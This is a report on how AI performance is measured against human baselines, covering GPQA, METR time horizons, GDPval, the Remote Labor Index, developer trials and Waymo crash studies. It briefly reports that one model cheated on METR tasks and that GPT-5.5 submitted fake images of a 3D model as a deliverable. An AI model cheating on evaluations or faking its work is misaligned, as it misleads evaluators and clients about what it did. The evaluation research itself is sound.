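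The next step is to find participants. A few benchmarks reuse work that clients have already paid professionals to do, but most need new people. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) recruited 424 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. It paid them £15 an hour, and they spent about three minutes on each question. It included simple questions to check attention, and excluded four people who failed them.

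Test makers also have to decide how much time and which tools people get. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters for questions about images. Participants who saw an image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards scored 66.9%, and 13 of 20 AI models beat them. When people read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they scored 81.0%, and only six of the same models beat them.

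Scoring can also differ between people and AI models. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, gives a model no points for an answer in the wrong format, so a model can score below random guessing. In *Humanity's First Exam*, a human reviewer marked the people's answers and an AI model marked the AI's. A second AI model checked the answers marked wrong and judged that only 3% might have been right.

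Finally, benchmark designers have to reduce many people's results to one number. If three people score 50%, 70% and 90%, an AI that scores 80% is better than the average person and worse than the best. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 517 people on small simulated worlds whose rules they had to discover. Because the participants' effort varied, the researchers set the human level at the 80th percentile, a score that about a fifth of participants exceeded.

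### GPQA and its four human lines

GPQA is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its creators paid people who had or were pursuing PhDs to write questions that would be hard to answer with a web search. Two other experts in the same field then tried each question, as did three skilled people from outside the field, who could use the web. The non-experts spent more than 35 minutes on each question on average, and correct answers earned large bonuses. The project cost about $120,000.

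Experts scored 65% on GPQA and non-experts 34%, where guessing would give 25%. An expert's answer can differ from the answer key because either the expert or the key is wrong. GPQA reports that in 25% of these disagreements, the expert's comments acknowledged or described a mistake. Counting those answers as correct adds about nine points, a quarter of the missing 35, and raises the expert score to about 74%.

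The 74% is best read as an estimate of the share of questions that have an answer experts can agree on. It is too high as a human baseline because it leaves out people's careless mistakes but not the AI's.

Most published GPQA scores for AI come from GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. It includes only questions that both experts answered correctly, or that one answered correctly while the other made a clear mistake. The selection rule also required that at most one of the three non-experts answered correctly. That limits the non-expert score to 33.3%, but Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives the human scores on these 198 questions as 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts. The 34% must belong to the larger set.

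Selection also inflates the original experts' score on the Diamond questions, so a fair comparison needs new test-takers. OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs, who scored just under 70%, according to a news report quoted by Human Progress. *GPQA*, a page on a UK government software site, gives the expert baseline as 69.7%.

| Human line | Score | Questions | Highest listed score below the line | First listed score above it |
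|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts with web access | 34% | Full set | Jamba 1.6 Mini, 32.1% | Mistral Small (February 2024), 50.8% |
| Experts | 65% | Full set | GPT-4o, 50.6% | o1-preview (September 2024), 73.3% |
| OpenAI's recruited experts | 69.7% | Diamond | GPT-4o, 50.6% | o1-preview (September 2024), 73.3% |
| Experts, admitted mistakes discounted | 74% | Full set | o1-preview, 73.3% | o1 (September 2024), 77.3% |

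All the AI scores are for the Diamond questions. Those in the top row come from Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, and the rest from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). Only the comparison with OpenAI's recruited experts uses the same questions for humans and AI.

OpenAI announced on 12 September 2024 that o1 was the first model to surpass these experts. If the experts gave one answer to each question, they got 138 of 198 right and o1 got 153. R is then 1.11, with a 95% interval from 0.98 to 1.25, so luck could explain o1's lead. A model needed about 156 correct answers, or 79%, to put the whole interval above 1. OpenAI's o3 scored 84% in Vals AI's test, so by this standard the models of 2025 were the first to surpass the experts. A question-by-question comparison might have shown a model's lead sooner, because the experts and the models answered the same questions, but it would require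 the experts' individual answers.

Test settings can also determine whether a model scores above or below the 74% line. Vals AI measured o1 at 73.2%, just under the line and four points below OpenAI's figure. GPT-5.1's scores differ much more, with 86.6% at Vals AI and 65.2% on the UK site. The UK run finished all 198 questions in about two minutes, so the model may have done little reasoning before it answered.

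By September 2026, Vals AI had stopped testing new models on GPQA Diamond because the scores had saturated. The best score on its list was 95.45%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Such high agreement with the answer key suggests that most of the key is correct, unless the models have learned to predict its mistakes or have seen the answers.

### How faults in a baseline move the date

An error in either side's score moves the apparent date of a crossing by roughly

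months of error = error in percentage points / points the AI gains per month

On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's scores rose from 50.6% for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 77.3% for o1 four months later, or almost seven points a month. Vals AI's scores then rose from 73.2% for o1 to 95.45% for a model from February 2026, or about 1.3 points a month. Scores would take six weeks to rise the nine points from the 65% line to the 74% line at the faster pace, and seven months at the slower one.

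Errors of this size are plausible, judging by three reviews of the field. Wei and colleagues assessed 115 human baselines against a checklist based on measurement research. Romero and colleagues, a group that includes Wei, summarise the recurring faults as small samples or convenience samples of people, different test items for people and models, and no estimate of uncertainty.

Kang and colleagues examined 101 reports on benchmarks that ask questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants, and only one stated a time limit. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. That figure is approximate, because when two of their reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

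A small human sample can make AI appear to pass the human average too early or too late. Suppose ten people average 70% and their scores typically differ from that average by 15 points. The true human average could easily be nine points higher or lower. If AI scores rise 1.3 points a month, AI could pass it seven months earlier or later than it appears to.

Unmotivated participants make AI appear to pass people earlier than it does. If people who try score 80% on four-option questions, and one participant in five clicks at random, the group's score falls to 69%. Attention checks catch some random clickers, but they miss people who make only a modest effort because they are paid the same regardless. Using the 80th percentile of human scores, as Warrier and colleagues do, reduces this problem, but it compares AI with a fairly good performer rather than a typical one.

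Unequal tools can make the measured crossing date too early or too late. If people lack a calculator and the model can run code, the date is too early. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, participants could use AI tools as long as they did not rely on them exclusively. A human score obtained this way rises as AI improves, so R could stay near 1 long after AI has passed people working alone.

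Wrong answer keys are more common than expert checking would suggest. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, written and reviewed by expert mathematicians. Epoch AI once estimated from a second review of a random sample that about 1 in 20 problems had errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported that 135 problems had been corrected and 12 removed, or 42% of the original 350. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose across the board but the ranking of models stayed much the same.

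If neither people nor AI match the wrong keys, both scores fall by the same proportion and R does not change. The crossing appears too late when people share the question writers' misconceptions. Suppose a fifth of the questions have wrong keys. People answer 70% of the other questions correctly and match half of the wrong keys, scoring 66%. An AI that answers 80% of the other questions correctly and matches none of the wrong keys scores 64%, so it appears to be behind people even though it is more accurate.

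Contamination, where a model has seen test questions during training, has the opposite effect. A model that can solve 60% of the questions without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test, scores 68%. It would therefore pass GPQA's 65% expert score about six months too early at the slower pace.

Even if exact copies of a test are removed from the training data, a model can piece together an answer from similar questions or exploit an accidental pattern in the test, as Melanie Mitchell explains in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. GPT-3 had matched or beaten people on four tests of analogies, including one where the task is to change one string of letters in the same way as another. Mitchell and Martha Lewis then gave people and GPT models versions of the letter problems with a reordered alphabet or with symbols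 in place of letters. People did about as well as before, but the models did substantially worse. GPT-3's apparent success in matching or passing people on the original questions therefore didn't extend to a general ability to make analogies.

### When the people who write the key are the limit

When a benchmark's answer key comes from human judgement, an AI that is already more accurate than the people who made the key can score lower as it improves further. Suppose a panel of doctors labels 1,000 scans and gets 100 of them wrong. Scored against those labels, an AI that is right about every scan gets 90%, while one that gives the same answers as the panel, including the mistakes, gets 100%.

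Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* illustrates this problem with chess. In 1970, grandmasters could have judged a chess program by grading its moves. This method would have worked for decades but begun to fail by the late 1990s, because the moves grandmasters preferred were not always the ones that won. Researchers can still rank chess programs by having them play each other, but most work has no such contest.

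Manheim imagines an AI that finds a cancer no doctor can see on the scan. The test counts this as a mistake, and people can find out that the AI was right only by checking whether the patient later develops a cancer that doctors can diagnose. Judging an AI's treatment advice is even harder, because if it recommends a drug that doctors consider wrong for the patient, they will reject the advice and never learn whether it would have worked.

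This ceiling matters less for finding when AI passes human performance than for measuring its performance after that. If individual doctors agree with a good panel on 85% of scans and an AI agrees on 95%, the AI has probably passed the typical doctor, even though the panel's labels are imperfect. But the score can't show how far the AI is ahead of the panel itself. Researchers can only measure that with an outcome that doesn't depend on expert opinion, such as a proof that a computer can check or patients' survival in a randomised trial. However, a trial of treatments that doctors believe to be harmful would be hard to justify.

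### Consistency and the single human line

Most benchmarks report how often a model is right on one attempt. *Humanity's First Exam* also measures whether it is right every time. Kelly and colleagues wrote three variations on each of their 136 questions, with changes such as different names or a new layout, for a total of 544. Each model answered every version six times. The strict score is the chance that a model gets all four versions of a question right on four attempts each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

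The top five of the 18 models scored 96% to 98% on a single attempt, but averaged 86% on the strict measure. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single attempt and 92.4% on the strict measure. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.4% and 73.7%, respectively.

People scored 90.8%. Each person answered each question once and saw none of the variations, so the comparable AI figure is the single-attempt score. Twelve of the 18 models have a single-attempt score above 90.8%, though only one has a strict score above it.

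Nobody has measured how consistent people are on this test, but we can estimate a range. If their mistakes were independent, they would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time (0.908^16). If a person who solved a question once always solved it and its variations, the figure would stay near 91%. People are probably somewhere in between, so the best models could be more or less consistent than people.

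The models' mistakes are far from independent. GPT-6.2 Astra fails the same few questions repeatedly, so its strict score is 92.4%. If its mistakes were independent, the score would be about 70%.

A single human score also hides differences between kinds of question. People were least accurate on mathematical and rule-following questions (76%) and most accurate on questions about images (84%). The AI models showed the reverse order, scoring 98% on the mathematical questions and 83% on images. Kelly and colleagues caution that only the order is comparable, because the human figures cover all 315 candidate questions and the AI figures only the final 136. Even so, a test maker who added more image questions would lower the AI's overall score relative to people's.

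Whether AI has reached "human level" on this test therefore depends on the kind of question and on whether success means one right answer or 16. The single-attempt rate may be enough for someone who checks each answer the AI drafts. A company that wants to automate a task without checking the answers needs the stricter 16-answer rate, for both the AI and the workers it would replace.

### Why benchmarks are still useful

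Evaluators can run a benchmark before anyone uses the model, but they can't collect field data until people use it for real work. OpenAI published o1's GPQA score while the public had access only to an early version and the company was still preparing the full model for release.

Evaluators can also repeat a benchmark exactly. Vals AI has results for 138 models or settings on the same 198 questions. The questions and the human score stay fixed, unlike in Hoxhunt's phishing tests, so every change in R comes from the AI's side. The cause may still be better elicitation or contamination rather than greater ability.

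Retesting an AI costs much less than retesting human experts. At the prices and answer lengths that Vals AI lists, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview can answer all 198 questions for about $18. An expert who spent 15 minutes on each question at $100 an hour would cost almost $5,000. This difference helps explain why evaluators constantly test new models but often keep the same human score for years, even if people have since changed how they work.

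The strongest argument for benchmarks is that they can test for dangerous abilities before anyone is harmed. Evaluators can ask a model questions to learn whether it could help with a chemical weapon, and keep the answers private, whereas waiting for poisonings would be unethical. *STREAM (ChemBio)* argues that published results give governments and others time to prepare safeguards. Early results matter most for models whose weights (the numbers that determine how they work) anyone can download, because a developer often can't reverse such a release.

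### Proposed repairs

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, written after consultation with 23 experts, asks developers to report enough detail for outsiders to judge a test. For a human baseline, a report should describe who took part and how the evaluators recruited them and got their best performance. Without a human baseline, the report should explain why and offer another comparison. It should also identify the exact model version, describe the elicitation methods and the model's safety restrictions, and give the number of runs.

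The developer must also state which results would show that a model has a dangerous ability and which would rule it out. This makes it harder to change the threshold after seeing the score. If publishing the details could help an attacker, the developer can give them to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead.

These rules cover reporting, so a developer could follow all of them and still use a poor test. They are also voluntary. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the standard with three spring 2025 reports by leading developers and found noticeable differences.

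Google DeepMind's plan, by Burnell and colleagues, divides thinking into ten abilities, including memory, attention and social understanding. It calls for several private tasks for each ability, which independent auditors would check. A representative sample of adults would do the same tasks as the AI, with the same instructions and tools. The AI would get a separate percentile for each ability, so it could be ahead of 99% of people in one and behind most people in another.

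Claims about the top of the range would require a large sample. If an AI beats every one of 300 randomly chosen adults, we can be 95% confident that it would beat at least 99% of all such adults. If it beats every one of 30, we can be equally confident only that it would beat at least about 90%. *Humanity's First Exam*, which shares three authors with the plan, had four people answer each question.

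Romero and colleagues propose a cheaper method. They take existing results from school and reasoning tests and use a language model to estimate how the world's population would have done. This avoids recruiting thousands of people, but the human baseline then depends partly on the model's estimate.

A representative sample would also be the wrong comparison for many decisions. Most adults would do badly on GPQA, so an AI could outscore them years before it outscored a working chemist.

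## Software and freelance work

Researchers have used automatically scored tasks, randomised trials with working developers, and records of developers' output to measure how well AI writes software. The results seem to conflict. By late 2026 the best models could complete programming tasks that take a person about a week. But in a 2025 trial, AI slowed experienced developers down, and in a 2026 study, developers who adopted AI wrote 17 times as much code but released only 30% more software.

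### Measuring ability by the length of the task

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ranks tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the task length, in skilled human time, at which a model succeeds in half its attempts. The horizon describes the difficulty of the task rather than the model's working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

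METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve of this form to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = k(ln H − ln t)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, p is the model's chance of completing it, H is the horizon, and k measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%.

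The professionals average about five years of experience but start each task with little background. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who already knew the code would finish sooner, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do what that person does in two hours.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about 50 minutes in March 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling roughly every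 3.6 months.

Long horizons are much less certain than short ones. Before the update, only five of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, and its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would take more than 16 months to go from the lowest figure to the highest.

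Estimates of how long tasks take humans are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, or about four months of progress. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Estimates of the speed of AI progress are therefore more reliable than estimates of the horizon at any one date, but both are needed to estimate when AI passes human performance.

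Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for models. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check. The November update added work that requires judgement, and the models did worse on it, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

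### Judging finished work against a professional's

OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, covers 44 occupations, from lawyers to mechanical engineers. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work and produced a finished piece for each, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. Other experts in the same occupation compare the model's version with the professional's without knowing which is which. The usual score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

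An AI exactly as good as the professionals would score more than 50%, because ties count in its favour. If a share s of comparisons are ties, it would win half of the rest and score 50% + s/2. In September 2025, OpenAI reported 47.6% for the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, which is less than an equally good model would score. In December it reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2. An equally good model would score that high only if about 42% of comparisons were ties, so GPT-5.2 was probably better than the professionals on these tasks.

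Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticize GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy when AI's effects are concentrated in a few. Their own benchmark covers fields such as chip design and cybersecurity. This selection can help a company decide where an expensive model is worth its price, but GDPval's is better suited to testing whether AI has passed professionals across the economy.

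The Remote Labor Index uses longer projects. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 jobs that freelancers had already completed for clients, in 23 fields including architecture, video animation and web applications. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, the projects took freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9 hours. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

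| Date | Best system | Accepted projects |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November score comes from Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2. At that score, about 99 of every 240 projects met the standard, up from six a year earlier. In the same announcement, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored about 21%, so the result depends heavily on the model.

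The success ratio R is hard to calculate here because the freelancer's work is the standard, so it passes by definition. If we set the human success rate at 100%, R is 0.41 and cannot exceed 1. But a second freelancer who repeated all 240 projects would not pass every time. If evaluators required work at least as good as the original, an equally skilled freelancer would pass about half the time, or more if there were many ties. If they required only work that a client would accept, the freelancer might nearly always pass. The score at which AI equals a professional is therefore between 50% and 100%. With 240 projects, the 95% interval for AI's score of 41.3% is about 35% to 48%, so AI had not yet reached 50%.

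Some of the rise came from better elicitation. In July, CAIS added a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. It also let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for other models. If every attempt used the full $150, each acceptable project would cost about $930 at a 16.1% success rate and about $360 at 41.3%. Clients had paid freelancers about $600 per project on average.

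The client must also check which projects are acceptable. CAIS tested whether AI could do this checking and found that automated evaluators overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of its model, which an evaluator could detect only by opening the model file and inspecting the shape.

Epoch AI ran a test even closer to ordinary employment, using its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) covers tasks including graphic design and planning research projects, and Epoch AI judged the work by the standard it applies to people. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, and none reached the standard for an employee.

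### METR's trials of developers with and without AI

METR has also measured uplift, in trials that compare developers' work with and without AI. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for about five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks they planned to do anyway, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When allowed AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

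METR began a larger trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. It published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). In this table, the speed ratio is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI, so a value above 1 means that AI makes the task faster.

| Estimate | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval | Speed ratio |
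|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast, early 2025 | −24% | – | 1.32 |
| Developers' belief after the trial | −20% | – | 1.25 |
| Measured, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Measured from August 2025, original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Measured from August 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

The developers in the first trial thought that AI had shortened their work by a fifth, but it had lengthened it by almost that much. This is a good reason to distrust surveys in which people estimate how much AI helps them.

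Neither result from the second trial rules out zero effect, but the evidence of a change since the first trial is stronger. If the two estimates for the original developers are independent, the effect of AI on their task time improved by about 31%, with an interval from 5% to 50%. However, the estimates aren't fully independent or comparable, since only ten of the 16 developers returned and METR had cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50.

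METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Those who expected the most from AI were more likely to stay out of the trial. Between 30% and 50% of participants also said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to half an hour each. The total falls from 20 hours to 14, a 30% reduction. If the developer submits only the six tasks that AI doesn't help with, the trial will show no effect. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the real speed-up.

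Other problems arose after developers submitted tasks. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. People who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited.

Time saved may not equal value gained. METR (2026) surveyed people about the two separately. A developer who uses AI to finish a minor feature in one hour instead of five has worked five times as fast, but might not have built the feature at all without AI.

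### Why AI alone and assisted people can give opposite results

A simple model shows how uplift differs from the success ratio. A developer gives each task to an AI, checks the result, and redoes the task by hand if the AI has failed. Let T be the time the task takes by hand, c the time spent on instructions and checking, and a the AI's success rate. If checking catches every failure, the average time with AI is c + (1 − a)T, and the speed ratio is

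U = T / (c + (1 − a)T)

AI saves time (U > 1) whenever instructing and checking it takes a smaller share of the normal time (c/T) than the share of tasks it completes (a).

Suppose the developer needs ten hours for a task and succeeds 90% of the time. An AI that succeeds half the time is much worse, with an R of 0.56, but if checking its work takes only one hour, the average time falls to six hours and U is 1.67. An AI that succeeds 95% of the time is better than the developer, with an R of 1.06, but if its code is so unfamiliar that checking takes ten hours, the average time rises to 10.5 hours and U is 0.95. Because the time saved also depends on checking, AI can speed people up long before it passes them and can still slow them down afterward.

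In this model, the 19% slowdown in METR's first trial means c/T exceeded a by 0.19. If the AI had completed 40% of the work, for example, the developers would have spent 59% of the time the tasks normally took on instructing and checking it. A developer who knew this would have stopped using AI, but these developers believed it was saving them time.

The slowdown is also consistent with the time horizons METR measured that spring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed half of the tasks that took a newcomer about 50 minutes. The developers knew their code well, yet their tasks took them about two hours on average.

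An earlier set of trials shows that AI can make people more productive even when it clearly hasn't passed human performance. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* reports on trials with 4,867 developers at three companies, some of whom were randomly chosen to get a tool that suggests the next piece of code. Developers who used it completed 26% more tasks (with a confidence interval of about 6% to 46%), though the tool could not have completed those tasks alone.

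### From more code to more software

A developer who writes code faster may still have to wait for a colleague to review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The target was the number of pull requests, sets of code changes that a developer submits for others to check and add to the product. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

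Monthly pull requests per active developer at one company rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, an increase by a factor of 2.09. He et al. do not attribute all of this to individual developers' use of AI. When they compared each developer's output before and after adoption, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month, output rose by a factor of 1.46. The full effect of AI could be larger, because better models or automated review may have helped all staff at once. It could also be smaller, because the company did not randomise who used AI, and two stricter methods gave gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level.

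The extra pull requests do not seem to be padding. Their median size grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share later reversed did not rise. However, AI adoption raised output by 44% in repositories started since 2022 and by only 12% in older ones, where the gain could be due to chance. This fits METR's finding that AI did little for experts on mature projects in early 2025.

Reviewing became the bottleneck because the company's total number of pull requests tripled while its number of reviewers grew by half, leaving each reviewer with twice as much to check. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over the reviews that people no longer did. A count of pull requests reflects the faster writing but misses the reduction in human checking, which might lead to faults that appear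 only later.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of adopting three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work independently.

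| Output | Amount after adoption, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at each stage because people still have to decide what to build, check it and prepare it for users. It shrinks further when the software reaches the public. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not. Either the extra apps were poor or users had not found them yet, and the data don't show which.

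A formula from METR (2026) shows how much a faster stage can raise total output. If AI makes coding g times as fast, and coding took up a share β of working time before AI, output rises by a factor of

[βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily extra code can make up for less of a developer's other work. Suppose coding takes 40% of a developer's time and AI makes it three times as fast. Output rises by a factor of 1.8 if σ is 2, but only 1.36 if σ is close to zero, when every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work. Demirer and colleagues estimated σ at 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at each stage. If that value applied here, output would rise by a factor of 1.40, and even infinitely fast coding would at most double the original output.

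AI could become much better at working alone while the amount of finished software rises only modestly. For example, a model could outperform a professional on individual coding tasks while the company using it releases little more software than before.

### Which measurements could have detected a crossing

| Measurement | Sign that AI has drawn level with a professional | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Same success rate as people on tasks of a given length | Depends on people's success rate |
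| GDPval | 50% plus half the share of ties | Between September and December 2025 |
| Remote Labor Index | A score between 50% and 100% | Not by November 2026 |
| Epoch AI's staff tasks | Work that meets the standard for employees | Not by November 2026 |
| METR's developer trials | None, because no arm has AI working alone | Cannot give one |
| Output studies | None, for the same reason | Cannot give one |

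The time horizon comes close to showing when AI passed human performance, but METR's 50% threshold is the AI's success rate and doesn't measure how often people succeed. If half of the professionals who attempt an unfamiliar five-hour task complete it, Opus 4.5 matched them at that length in November 2025. If 80% complete it, AI would have needed about eight more months to reach that rate, assuming that a model's horizon at 80% success is a fifth of its horizon at 50% and that horizons double every 3.6 months. Publishing people's success rate for each task length would remove much of this uncertainty.

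GDPval and the Remote Labor Index differ by at least 11 months on when AI drew level with professionals. GDPval tasks come with a clear brief and the necessary files, and many of them end in a document. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects use 72 file types, and a client won't accept a building plan or an animation with one serious fault. Each result can be correct for its own kind of work, so a single date for all professional work would be misleading.

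The developer trials give only indirect evidence. If AI could reliably have done the tasks in early 2025, the developers could have handed them over and saved a lot of time, so the slowdown suggests it could not. But even with a very capable AI, developers could have been slowed down by checking its work. A speed-up in a later trial would be equally ambiguous, as experience with code completion shows.

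Output data can show that people have adopted AI, but as with phishing, adoption is poor evidence that AI does better work. By April 2026, the company that He and colleagues studied labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI, but developers still chose the tasks, gave the instructions and corrected the results.

### Testing people and AI together

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that researchers pay too much attention to whether AI beats people. Developers improve what benchmarks measure, so tests of AI alone encourage them to build replacements for workers. These tests also give no credit for asking a useful question, admitting uncertainty or explaining a result to a colleague. Kulveit and colleagues cite research by Bansal and others in which making an AI more accurate could make the human-AI team perform worse, because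 people found it harder to predict when the AI would be wrong.

One proposed experiment would give developers real tasks from GitHub under four conditions: a person alone, AI alone, a person working with AI in real time, and a person who delegates to AI and checks the result later. Evaluators would measure the quality and speed of the work, whether people accepted the right suggestions, and whether their own skills improved. The main advantage for detecting when AI passes people is that the experiment would measure both R and the uplift on the same tasks, so it could show directly whether an AI that outperforms a developer also makes that developer faster.

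Tests with people are slow and expensive, and people differ in skill and effort. Kulveit and colleagues accept this and would use cheap tests of AI alone for early screening and test with people only when systems are close to release. They also suggest having AI imitate human partners in early rounds, but warn that the imitations may lack people's biases and fatigue.

A more serious problem is that the proposed design needs people who will work without AI. METR found that by late 2025, many of the developers who benefit most from AI were refusing to do so. Team results also depend on how well each person uses AI. If teams improve from one year to the next, the cause could be a better model or more practice with the tools, so team scores are a poor way to tell when AI passed human performance. A regulator who wants to know what an AI agent could do unsupervised would still need to test the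 agent on its own.

METR has since tried a design that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of working time to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The design can track progress between models, but because every participant gets one, it can't show how people using either model compare with a person working alone.

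## Driverless cars: simulated crashes and crash rates on the road

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In 2022, it published a laboratory comparison of its driving system with a human standard. The system also has a long record on real roads, which Waymo researchers first compared with human crash rates in December 2023. Crashes are failures, so R here is the human crash rate divided by Waymo's.

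### A test on reconstructed fatal crashes

*Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) describes computer replays of real crashes with Waymo's system in place of one of the drivers. Waymo (2021) said it knew of no earlier published study of this kind. The researchers began with all 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo's taxis operate. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the 91 that had usable records, without knowing that Waymo would use the reconstructions. The researchers then excluded vehicles unlike Waymo's, roads with speed limits above 45 mph and streets that had since changed, which left 72.

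In simulations of fatal crashes, Waymo's system avoided all 52 collisions when it replaced the driver whose unexpected action had started the crash, and 32 of 39 when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These figures can't show that it drives better than people, because the sample includes only crashes that human drivers failed to avoid. The human success rate would be zero however well people drive in general. Police also reported that many of the drivers were impaired.

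In 2022, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues added a human standard. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* compared Waymo's system with NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict), a computer model of a sober driver who is always watching the danger. The model uses data from real crashes and near-crashes to estimate when such a driver would react. It responds sooner when the signs of danger build up faster, then brakes or swerves about as hard as people do in near-crashes. No real driver is always this attentive, so NIEON is a higher standard than the average driver.

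The comparison covers only 16 of the 39 runs. In 20 of the others, Waymo's system stayed out of danger without any emergency manoeuvre, and in the remaining three, another vehicle hit it from behind.

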